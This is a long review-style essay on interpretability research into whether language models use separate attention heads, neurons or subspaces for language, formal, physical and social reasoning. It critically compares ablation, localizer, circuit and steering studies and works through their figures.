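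Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar division with a different method. They presented seven relations, such as opposites and synonyms, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They selected one group of heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues had, and another by whether their outputs for a relation stayed similar across formats. In each of the four models they tested, the top ten heads from the two groups had at most one in common.

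They then built a vector from each group and added it to a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. For the word "salty", these were the largest increases in the probability of the next token in Llama-3.1-70B:

| Format the vector came from | Heads selected by causal effect | Heads selected for similarity across formats |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
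| French, open-ended | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The causal heads' outputs combined the relation with the answer's format. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. The other group's outputs represented the relation more abstractly, but they had little effect unless the prompt already contained the relation. Yang and colleagues' heads helped when the prompt contained only a single word, so they probably aren't the same as this group.

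Different prompt formats can use different directions in the activations while sharing the heads that produce them. When Opiełka and colleagues copied activations from one format to another, they found the same causal heads as before.

This may also explain some conflicting results about circuits. Several studies use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuits for new versions of this task reused every component of the original circuit and only added connections. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits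 in Language Models* (2026) compared the connections and the signals that pass along them, and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. These findings could all be true if the same heads pass different signals along different connections.

Shared heads are weak evidence that two prompts use the same method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward networks lowered accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily because many of their components are used in almost everything the model does. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence than a count of shared components, because they also showed that the heads' outputs were specific to the task and had similar effects when taken from different prompts.

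### What this means for the three readings

The selection reading is partly right about instructions and examples. A model seems to identify the task from each in partly different ways, and removing certain attention heads can stop instructions from working while leaving examples almost as effective. But these are differences in how the model identifies the task, not in the kind of reasoning it then uses. They also explain little of the variation in accuracy. Although the two kinds of prompt relied on mostly different heads, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 84.6% across Davidson and colleagues' tasks with ten examples and 85.1% with the five best instructions for each task.

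There is less evidence that different wordings of one instruction select different machinery. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) estimated how activations change when a prompt asks about a different attribute of the same material. In most layers, an estimate based on a paraphrase of the new prompt also predicted the activations under the original wording. So paraphrases have broadly similar effects inside the model, as expected if they use shared machinery. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that similar prompts can still differ in accuracy because they engage the shared heads to different degrees or also cue another task. This explanation is incomplete, since those heads account for as little as 10% of performance on some tasks.

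The measurement reading can't explain all of these results, because disabling or copying activations changed the models' answers while the scoring stayed the same. But it does apply to part of the evidence for separate heads. Davidson and colleagues measured a head's effect by the probability of the first token of the right answer, so a head that only stopped the model from starting with "The capital of Egypt is" would get a high score even though it had nothing to do with knowing the capital. This may explain some of the difference between instructions and examples, because examples show the model how to lay out an answer and a short instruction often doesn't.

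Most of the tasks in these studies need only one fact or one change to a word, and the answer is usually a single word. The largest model that Todd, Davidson, Yang, Opiełka and their colleagues tested has 72 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also tried three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is. Activating the heads for both steps recovered between 12% and 50% of performance, so the mechanism extends at least to some two-step tasks. These experiments don't test whether it also explains success and failure in long mathematical or logical arguments. In a long argument, the model also reads its own earlier steps, which could strengthen a weak signal about the task or commit the model to the wrong task.

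## Do different kinds of reasoning use different neurons?

Comparing different tasks tests for separate reasoning abilities more directly than comparing different prompts for the same task. Most researchers who do this have taken their categories from studies of the human brain.

*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews evidence for a network of frontal and temporal areas, mainly in the left hemisphere, that responds selectively to language. People with damage confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believe. Other networks support those abilities. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, and people rely on it for mathematics, logic and reading computer code. The theory of mind network becomes active when people think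 about what others believe or want, and another network becomes active when they predict how objects will behave.

Neuroscientists dispute parts of this map, and some object that it relies too heavily on brain imaging. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, so it is not a module for formal reasoning.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used localizers to look for similar networks in language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". A unit here is one entry in the list of activations that a layer passes on. For each unit, they computed a t-value, which is the difference between its average activation on sentences and on made-up words, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units, and they counted the 1% with the highest t-values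 as its language units.

Setting the language units to zero severely damaged performance on language tests in all ten models. With those units zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It still produced the usual ending when the same number of random units were zeroed instead. Using the same approach, AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social reasoning in only four. Either most of the models had no such units, or the localizers couldn't find them.

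### Tracing an answer back to neurons

Han and colleagues, the MIT group that used GPT-2 as a control, searched for the neurons that determine a model's answers rather than those that respond most to a type of text. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers.

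| Domain | Tasks | Original version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" → men | "Some customers know this" → man |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = → 3 | 130 − 129 = → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Rubber duck dropped in a bath → floats | Iron chain dropped in a pool → sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition → joyful | Ali lost the competition → sad |

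The formal domain contains nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks, and seven tasks about code or lists of numbers. For each model, Han and colleagues used only the pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. They dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of the task's pairs; random guessing would achieve this on 25%.

To measure one neuron's contribution, a researcher could run the model on "86 + 15 =", overwrite the neuron with its activation from "86 + 16 =", and see how far the answer shifts from 101 towards 102. But Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, so this would take about 1.77 million runs for each problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

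attribution of neuron i = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and L is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The derivative ∂L/∂zᵢ is how fast L changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative prompt, and the derivative is 0.2. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron with the same difference in activation but no influence on the answer has an attribution of 0.

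The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only approximately true, so Han and colleagues later checked the results by overwriting neurons. For each task, they summed each neuron's attributions over all the examples and kept the top 0.1%, counting only neurons that supported the right answer.

### How many neurons do two tasks share?

Han and colleagues compared the lists for each pair of tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

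These percentages are raw Jaccard values, since Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps only to draw a diagram. They are easier to interpret as numbers of neurons. Two lists of n neurons each, with a Jaccard index of J, share 2nJ / (1 + J) neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, each list has 1,769 neurons.

| Two tasks in Qwen2.5-32B | Jaccard index | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 12.4% | About 390 (22% of each list) |
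| Different domains | 2.6% | About 90 (5%) |
| Random lists of the same length | 0.05% | About 2 (0.1%) |

These counts give some support to both sides of the dispute. Tasks in the same domain share over four times as many top neurons as tasks in different domains, as we would expect if the model had separate subsystems. But about 78% of a task's top neurons are not on the list for a typical task in the same domain, so there is no single set of "formal reasoning neurons" that every formal task uses. Tasks in different domains also share about 50 times as many neurons as random lists would.

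The comparison with random lists overstates the sharing because random lists draw equally on all the model's neurons, whereas the top neurons for all three kinds of reasoning lie mostly in the middle and late layers. If they all came from the same tenth of the model's neurons, chance would give about 18 shared neurons, and the observed 90 would be five times that.

Noise in the rankings could also make two tasks look more different than they are. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues measured this noise for 67 grammar tests. They picked the top 1% of units for each test twice, using a different half of the sentences each time, and the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units. Han and colleagues used a different method, but if their lists are about as reliable, noise explains less than half of the 78%.

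The separation is clearest among the highest-ranked neurons. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the Jaccard index was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. At that threshold, two tasks in the same domain share about 25% of their neurons and two tasks in different domains share about 19%, compared with 5% by chance. So the most influential neurons are fairly specialised, and many of the weaker ones are used in several domains. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports a similar pattern from a network analysis, with distinct clusters of modules but no highly localised skills.

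### Overwriting the neurons

Shared neurons matter only if the model uses them for both tasks. To test this, Han and colleagues overwrote one task's top neurons while the model did another task. For example, while the model predicts what some Python code prints, they could replace the activations of the top addition neurons with those from a version of the code that prints something else. If the model also relies on these neurons for code, the replacement pushes it towards the wrong output.

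Across all 2,070 combinations of a list and another task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains.

| Domain the neurons came from | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
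| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain had equal weight, the average drop would be 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the drops within and outside the domain didn't differ to a statistically significant degree. Social tasks lost 3.7 points when the overwritten neurons came from other domains, nearly half the loss when they came from other social tasks.

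These drops also exaggerate how much a model would lose without the neurons, since each overwritten neuron now carries evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues tried more neutral replacements in Qwen2.5-32B, and the drops within each domain were much smaller:

| Domain | Values from the alternative problem | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
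| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Overwriting the neurons with average values or zeros lowered scores on tasks in other domains by at most 0.7 points on average, so the damage was still selective. But the model could mostly do without these neurons, presumably because many others carry some of the same information. Overwriting more neurons did more damage and was less selective. When Han and colleagues overwrote the top 5% with values from the alternative problem, Qwen2.5-32B lost 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains.

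In one demonstration, researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they set the physical reasoning neurons to zero instead, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This fits a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question.

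Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons reduce interference between kinds of reasoning. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require deduction, guesses about motives and some physics, and running these computations together in the same neurons could corrupt them. Training a model on one skill could also disrupt another that uses the same neurons. Brains have another reason to specialise, because active neurons use energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using more neurons. The resemblance to the brain is less certain than the division itself, because researchers haven't tested many of these tasks on people in brain scanners.

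### Could the groups come from wording or format?

The GPT-2 control tests whether the groups come only from vocabulary, such as words for objects in physical problems and people in social ones. GPT-2 got both versions of a pair right on 77% of the language problems, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. These three scores are below the 25% expected by chance because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57.

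GPT-2 isn't an ideal control, however. It has only 36,864 neurons, so its top 0.1% is 37 neurons. Its output also hardly changes between the two versions of a reasoning problem, so attribution patching has little to measure. Its lists would therefore be noisy whether the large models' groups came from words or from reasoning. A fairer control would be an early training checkpoint of one of the large models, which would have the same number of neurons but less ability.

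Han and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how similar their prompts were. Sorting by shared words barely recovered the four domains (an agreement of 0.12). Sorting by sentence meaning did better (0.39), but still much worse than sorting by neurons (0.78). They then predicted neuron overlap from both prompt similarity and whether two tasks belonged to the same domain. Domain still had an effect, but its coefficient was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures of similarity. Shared meaning therefore seems to account for a good part of the pattern. But controlling for meaning may hide some real specialisation, because problems that need the same kind of reasoning tend to be about similar things.

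Zhou and colleagues found that a task's format affects which neurons rank highest, and this effect is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks have the same layout, with two solved examples followed by a choice between words such as "floats" and "sinks". The attributions come from the last token before the answer, so a neuron that helps the model write numbers could rank highly on many arithmetic tasks without contributing to the arithmetic.

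The formal tasks are varied, which reduces this concern somewhat. Their answers include digits, number words, logical formulas, "yes" or "no", and fruit names taken from lists in Python code. Three social tasks also use the same layout as most of the physical ones, so layout should make those two domains look more alike. The shared layout may be one reason the physical tasks overlap most with other domains.

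### Are logic and arithmetic one ability?

The formal domain includes near-duplicate tasks, such as the same kinds of sums in digits and in words, and very different ones, such as syllogisms and Python loops. If only the near-duplicates shared neurons, the domain would be several smaller groups. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share more neurons than tasks from different domains do, but they give no separate figure for logic and arithmetic.

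We can sort the 20 formal tasks into three types: arithmetic, logic, and code or number lists. Of the 190 possible pairs, 63 are of the same type and 127 are of different types. If pairs of different types overlapped by only 3.1%, as tasks from different domains do, pairs of the same type would need an average overlap of 37% to produce the domain's average of 14.2%. That is plausible, so the overlap figures don't show that the formal domain is a unit.

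The ablation figures are more informative. If overwriting one type's neurons lowered scores on the other types by only 3.0 points, scores on tasks of the same type would have to fall by about 90 points on average to produce the overall drop of 32.0, which is hard to believe. If they fell by 60 points instead, scores on the other types would still fall by about 18. At least some types of formal reasoning therefore probably depend on the same neurons.

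Logic might still be separate from arithmetic. About half of the pairs of different types combine arithmetic with code or number lists. If these pairs lost about 33 points and the rest lost 3, the average would still be 18. Kean and Boix-Adsera's results also suggest a separation, since ablating the logic subspace they found barely affected multiplication.

### Grammar circuits that barely overlap

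Hanna and colleagues seem to contradict the result for language. They tested a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between knowing the rules and patterns of a language and using language to reason or recall facts. If models had a unified language network, the circuits for different grammatical tasks should overlap heavily. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 15% for two tasks about grammar or word meaning, 11% for two tasks about reasoning or facts, and 11% for one task of each kind. In Llama-3-8B, even the circuits for arithmetic and for judging which year comes later did not overlap unusually heavily.

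When they ran one task through another task's circuit, they measured the result by the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the normal model's performance on the task, m_∅ is its performance when it receives a misleading input, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit receives the right activations. A circuit that fully reproduces the model's performance has F = 1. The median F was 0.11 when a circuit for one grammar or word-meaning task was tested on another, and 0.14 when a circuit for one reasoning or factual task was tested on another. Between the two groups, it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. The circuits for grammar and word-meaning tasks therefore have something in common, but a circuit for one task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

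Hanna and colleagues used much the same methods as Han and colleagues, with minimal pairs, attribution and activations from alternative inputs, and several of the same language tasks. The main difference is probably how much of the model each group included. Hanna and colleagues kept adding connections until a circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, so their circuits contain general-purpose components as well as specialised ones. Every circuit included every feed-forward network. Han and colleagues kept only the most influential neurons. When they widened their lists to 5%, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found. The match may be partly coincidental, because one group counted neurons and the other counted connections, and the models differed in size. Still, the results are compatible if models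 have small specialised parts within a much larger shared system.

The large share of agreement tasks probably also made the language domain look more unified in the study by Han and colleagues. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, such as matching "these" with a plural noun, and three of those five test almost the same rule. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that tests of determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, and tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Apart from agreement, tests in the same category of grammar shared less than 14%.

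### Units that respond and units that matter

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used localizers on 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find social units, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs to ten stories about outdated photographs. To find mathematical units, they compared 100 sums with numbers between 100 and 200 to 100 sums with numbers between 1 and 20. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values in each comparison. On all three tests of reasoning about false beliefs, zeroing the mathematical units hurt performance more than zeroing the social ones.

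This is strong evidence against these localizers but much weaker evidence against separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. A unit with a high t-value may have no effect on the answer, and the comparison can miss units that affect it. A unit that does the same work in easy and hard sums has a t-value near zero, so the localizer may select units that respond to large numbers instead of units that add them.

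Jamaa and colleagues also found that zeroing the "bottom" 1% of units hurt performance on MATH more than zeroing the top 1%. They describe the bottom units as the least active and call the result unexpected. But they ranked units by t-value, and the lowest t-values are negative, so the bottom units are those that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones. It isn't surprising that zeroing them hurts performance in mathematics. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better control.

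Zeroing can also mislead because, in some models, a few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them damages almost everything the model does. Hanna and colleagues argue that localizers tend to pick out these units, which might explain why the mathematical units mattered so much for social reasoning. They raise the same objection to the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Zeroing a random 1% of units as a control doesn't answer the objection, because that sample would contain few of the units with unusually large activations.

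Outlier units with large activations don't dominate every localizer, though. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues randomly labelled grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the lists of top-ranked units from separate halves of the data shared only 1% of their units, as expected by chance. If the outliers always ranked highest, the lists should have shared many more.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used better localizers to test whether models have common machinery for working out what people think and understanding implied meaning, such as irony. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new texts based on materials from brain-imaging studies. Some pairs of texts differed only in the question. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros in a game, but a glitch changes the offer to one euro and Ben rejects it. The social question is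 what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he will have.

Tsvilodub and colleagues first compared scores across 48 models and found a correlation of 0.68 between social reasoning and understanding implied meaning. Social reasoning scores predicted scores on implied meaning better than two tests of general language ability did. This makes general language ability a less likely explanation for the correlation, but general reasoning ability could still explain it.

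They then zeroed the social units in 20 models. Accuracy fell on both social reasoning and implied meaning, and it fell further than when they zeroed control units with t-values near zero. On the scale of their regression, the drop was 0.25 for social reasoning, only 0.06 more than with the control units, and 0.30 for implied meaning, only 0.07 more. About three quarters of each drop seems to come from zeroing units of any kind. The analysis also didn't show that accuracy fell more on implied meaning than on the tests of general language ability.

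Only localizers based on beliefs or economic games did more damage than their controls, in some cases only marginally. A localizer based on communication, including irony and deceit, did not, although it should have been the most relevant to implied meaning. Zeroing the units from the successful localizers also lowered accuracy on entity tracking, tested here as remembering which object is in which box. The shared units may therefore track people, objects and places rather than represent minds in particular.

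These results conflict less with those of Han and colleagues than they seem to. In people, understanding implied meaning draws on the theory of mind network, so it belongs to the same domain as reasoning about beliefs. Han and colleagues also found that social reasoning was the least clearly separated of their four domains. But if entity tracking depends on the same units, the social domain isn't self-contained.

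| Study | How the researchers chose the parts | What replaced their activations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Estimated effect on the answer, top 0.1% | Values from the alternative problem | Shared formats and near-duplicate tasks |
| Hanna and colleagues | Estimated effect on the answer, enough for 85% of performance | Values from the alternative problem | General components can hide specialised ones |
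| Jamaa and colleagues | Difference in response, top 1% | Zeros | Narrow comparisons and an unsuitable control |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Difference in response, at most the top 1% | Zeros | Control units did most of the damage too |

Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer is a better way to find what a model uses, so the results of Han and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues should count for more. The best test of this explanation of the disagreement would apply both selection methods to the same neurons in the same model, use several answer formats in every domain, and replace the activations in the same way. If replacing the activations of the mathematical neurons still damaged social reasoning more than replacing those of the social neurons, the problem would lie with the supposed division between domains and not with the localizers.

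## Can one kind of reasoning be removed and the rest left intact?

Present evidence suggests that removing one kind of reasoning and leaving the rest intact is only partly possible. Researchers have stopped models from judging whether arguments are valid without making them forget facts, and have damaged one model's arithmetic while leaving its logic scores almost unchanged. In both cases they removed directions rather than particular neurons. But some of the abilities that survived needed little reasoning, and an ablation can delete the result of reasoning without removing the reasoning itself.

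### Separable without dedicated neurons

Han and colleagues looked for abilities in individual neurons, but two abilities can be separable even if every neuron serves both. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers need two numbers from it: L for a logic problem and A for a sum. The layer stores them as

neuron 1 = 0.8L − 0.6A
neuron 2 = 0.6L + 0.8A

This is a rotation by about 37 degrees. Later layers can undo it:

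L = 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2
A = −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2

If L is 10 and A is 5, different ablations have these effects:

| Removed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | L, as later layers read it | A, as later layers read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| The direction for L | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Removing the direction for L changes both neurons, but it destroys L and leaves A unchanged. Zeroing either neuron corrupts both L and A, so someone who ablated only neurons would wrongly conclude that logic and arithmetic are inseparable here.

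Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of separability. At the strictest level, each task has its own neurons. At the next, a rotation reveals a subspace for each task, at right angles to the others. At the loosest, the subspaces can meet at other angles, so separating them takes stretching and skewing as well as rotation. Each level includes the stricter ones.

They tested these levels on recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. The networks had only 256 neurons each. To measure a double dissociation, they used an index:

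index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger side effect

The index is the smaller intended drop in accuracy minus the larger side effect, or zero if the result is negative. In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a cue for which one to report. They scored 87.2% on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion, close to guessing, and to 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended drop was 31.4 points and the larger side effect was 3.6 points, so the index was about 0.28. It could hardly have exceeded 0.37, because guessing scores 50%. Only the least constrained kind of subspace scored this high, while neurons and rotated subspaces scored close to zero.

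Other networks learned 11 tasks each. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have little in common, pointing in the opposite direction from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh neurons, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

| What the researchers removed | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
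|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, ablating neurons gave no sign of a division that ablating subspaces made clear.

A flexible enough search might find a division where none exists, so the results need to be compared with controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned subspaces had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for randomly oriented subspaces with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for subspaces fitted to shuffled answers. As expected, the index never exceeded about 0.05 for two tasks that share a computation, such as comparing stimuli with and without a delay between them.

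Even the separable tasks were only partly separate. When Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy on both tasks fell to about 72%. They also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore hold information about a task without the network depending on that direction.

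This is a problem for their evidence from language models, which concerns grammar and meaning. They looked for one subspace in which sentences with the same grammatical structure are close together, and another in which paraphrases are. A sentence about whales breathing through blowholes, for example, has the same structure as one about snakes smelling through tongues. They checked which sentences were nearest neighbours in each subspace. In GPT-2 XL, dividing up the neurons did not separate grammar from meaning at all, but the general linear method separated them well. Sentences with the same structure were nearest neighbours in the meaning subspace only about a twentieth as often as in the grammar subspace.

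Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that grammar and meaning separate under ablation, but the tests they report for language models measure only this kind of retrieval, and they name behavioural tests as a next step. Until someone removes the grammar subspace and checks whether the model still understands sentences, the result shows where information is available, but not whether the model uses it. The result also concerns grammar and meaning, which aren't two kinds of reasoning.

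### A subspace for judging arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera did carry out the ablation, in their experiment with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Each of the 10,720 problems gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For the rule "If A, then B", there are four basic forms:

| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | B is true | Yes |
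| A is false | B is false | No |
| B is true | A is true | No |
| B is false | A is false | Yes |

The model has to combine two pieces of information, whether the fact concerns A or B and whether it affirms or denies, because neither alone determines the answer.

To find the subspace, they reversed the ablation formula given earlier, so that it keeps a few directions at one layer and averages out the rest:

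h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

They applied this at every token, let the later layers run normally, and adjusted U to minimise

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for the next token t, q(t) is the altered model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the intact model is certain of its answer and the altered one gives that answer a probability of 50%, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. This objective does not use the correct answers, so it finds directions that preserve whatever the model already does, including its mistakes.

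They repeated the search at 15 depths with different numbers of directions. Early layers needed many directions, but two were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen and one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They then removed those directions without further training.

| Test | Intact model | Directions removed | Only those directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments | 99% | 51% | 99% |
| Factual knowledge, word recall, one-digit multiplication | Normal | Almost unchanged | At or below chance |
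| Multi-step deduction | 74% (Qwen), 99% (Gemma) | Worse | Worse |

The first row averages the two models. The results were nearly the same when the rule was phrased in ways the search had not used and when the arguments were made of invented words, so the directions aren't tied to particular vocabulary. Removing the directions also barely changed the models' predictions for ordinary text.

### What did the ablation remove?

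One or two directions seem too few to carry out logical reasoning, but they are enough to hold its result. Removing them could therefore block the answer while leaving the reasoning intact, just as cutting the wire between a calculator's processor and its display would stop answers from appearing without stopping the arithmetic.

The timing fits this explanation, at least in Qwen. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer, and by layer 21, one layer before the ablation, these could classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly. The earlier layers had already processed the argument with all 4,096 directions, so keeping only two at layer 22 doesn't show that two are enough for logic. If the model is still combining several pieces of information at earlier layers, that would also explain why it needs more directions there.

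The evidence from Gemma is less clear. In that model, the classifiers reached near-perfect accuracy only at layer 24, three layers after the ablation. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted a two-direction version of Gemma's subspace, the arguments clustered by form as well as by validity. So the subspace may also hold some of the intermediate results.

The directions may simply encode the answer labels, "1" and "2". This is largely true of the last layer examined in Qwen. Removing the subspace found there reduced accuracy on factual questions to 0% when the labels were 1 and 2, but had no effect when they were A and B. The contrast was weaker in Gemma. But the labels can't explain the result from the middle layers, because removing those directions barely reduced accuracy on factual questions labelled 1 and 2.

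In the multi-step deduction task, the model reads shuffled statements such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", and must answer questions such as whether Hannah is a snick. Removing the subspace lowered performance on this task too. But this task and the one-step arguments both require the model to judge whether a statement follows from premises, so they could share a direction for the verdict without sharing the steps that lead to it. Keeping only the subspace also lowered performance, so longer deductions need something else from that layer.

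A better test would have the model supply an argument's conclusion instead of judging the argument. If the model could still do so after the ablation, the ablated directions encoded only its judgment of the argument.

The control tasks also limit what we can conclude about kinds of reasoning. One-digit products such as 4 × 9 are easy to memorise, but Kean and Boix-Adsera did not use two-digit products because Qwen got only half of them right. Their test of abstract patterns was too hard for Qwen, which scored 54% where guessing gives 50%. The factual knowledge score averages 59 sets of questions, only three of which are about logic or fallacies, so a 30-point fall on all three would lower the average by only 1.5 points. The experiment therefore separates judging arguments from remembering things much more convincingly than logic from arithmetic.

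That reduces the conflict with Han and colleagues, who grouped logic with arithmetic. Even a clean separation on harder sums would be compatible with their result, because the two abilities could still share neurons, as L and A do in the two-neuron example.

### Recalling and working out

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates questions that need reasoning from those that need a remembered fact. For each kind of question, they averaged the activations at the last token, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated the two kinds across subjects, languages and question formats in all four model families they tested.

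Hong and colleagues' data look more like a continuous scale than the switch between two modes that they describe. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needed, from 0 to 1. Questions with higher ratings tended to have activations further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama-3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

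Their main causal test was steering. Pushing activations towards the reasoning end improved answers to reasoning questions, and pushing them the other way improved recall. They used a separate set of questions to choose how hard to push, and chose which way to push according to the type of question. This shows that the direction affects the answers, but not whether recall would still work if reasoning were removed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, and examines whether that direction stays the same when further training changes the model.

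In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report a double dissociation, which steering can't provide. They identified layers, heads and neurons that seemed specialised for recall or for reasoning, and disabled each group in turn.

| Disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
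| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Separate subsystems would produce this pattern, but the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so each of the large drops amounts to four or five questions at most. Some of the reasoning questions also don't require reasoning. In one, the model is given the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and has to say which continent Paris is in, which most models can answer without those facts. Others are much harder puzzles about the grammar of unfamiliar languages.

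Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning in three families of models, but they name only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in their description of the experiment. The layers they consistently classed as specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 of 28, while the recall layers included 17, 19 and 25, which is hard to reconcile with a division by depth.

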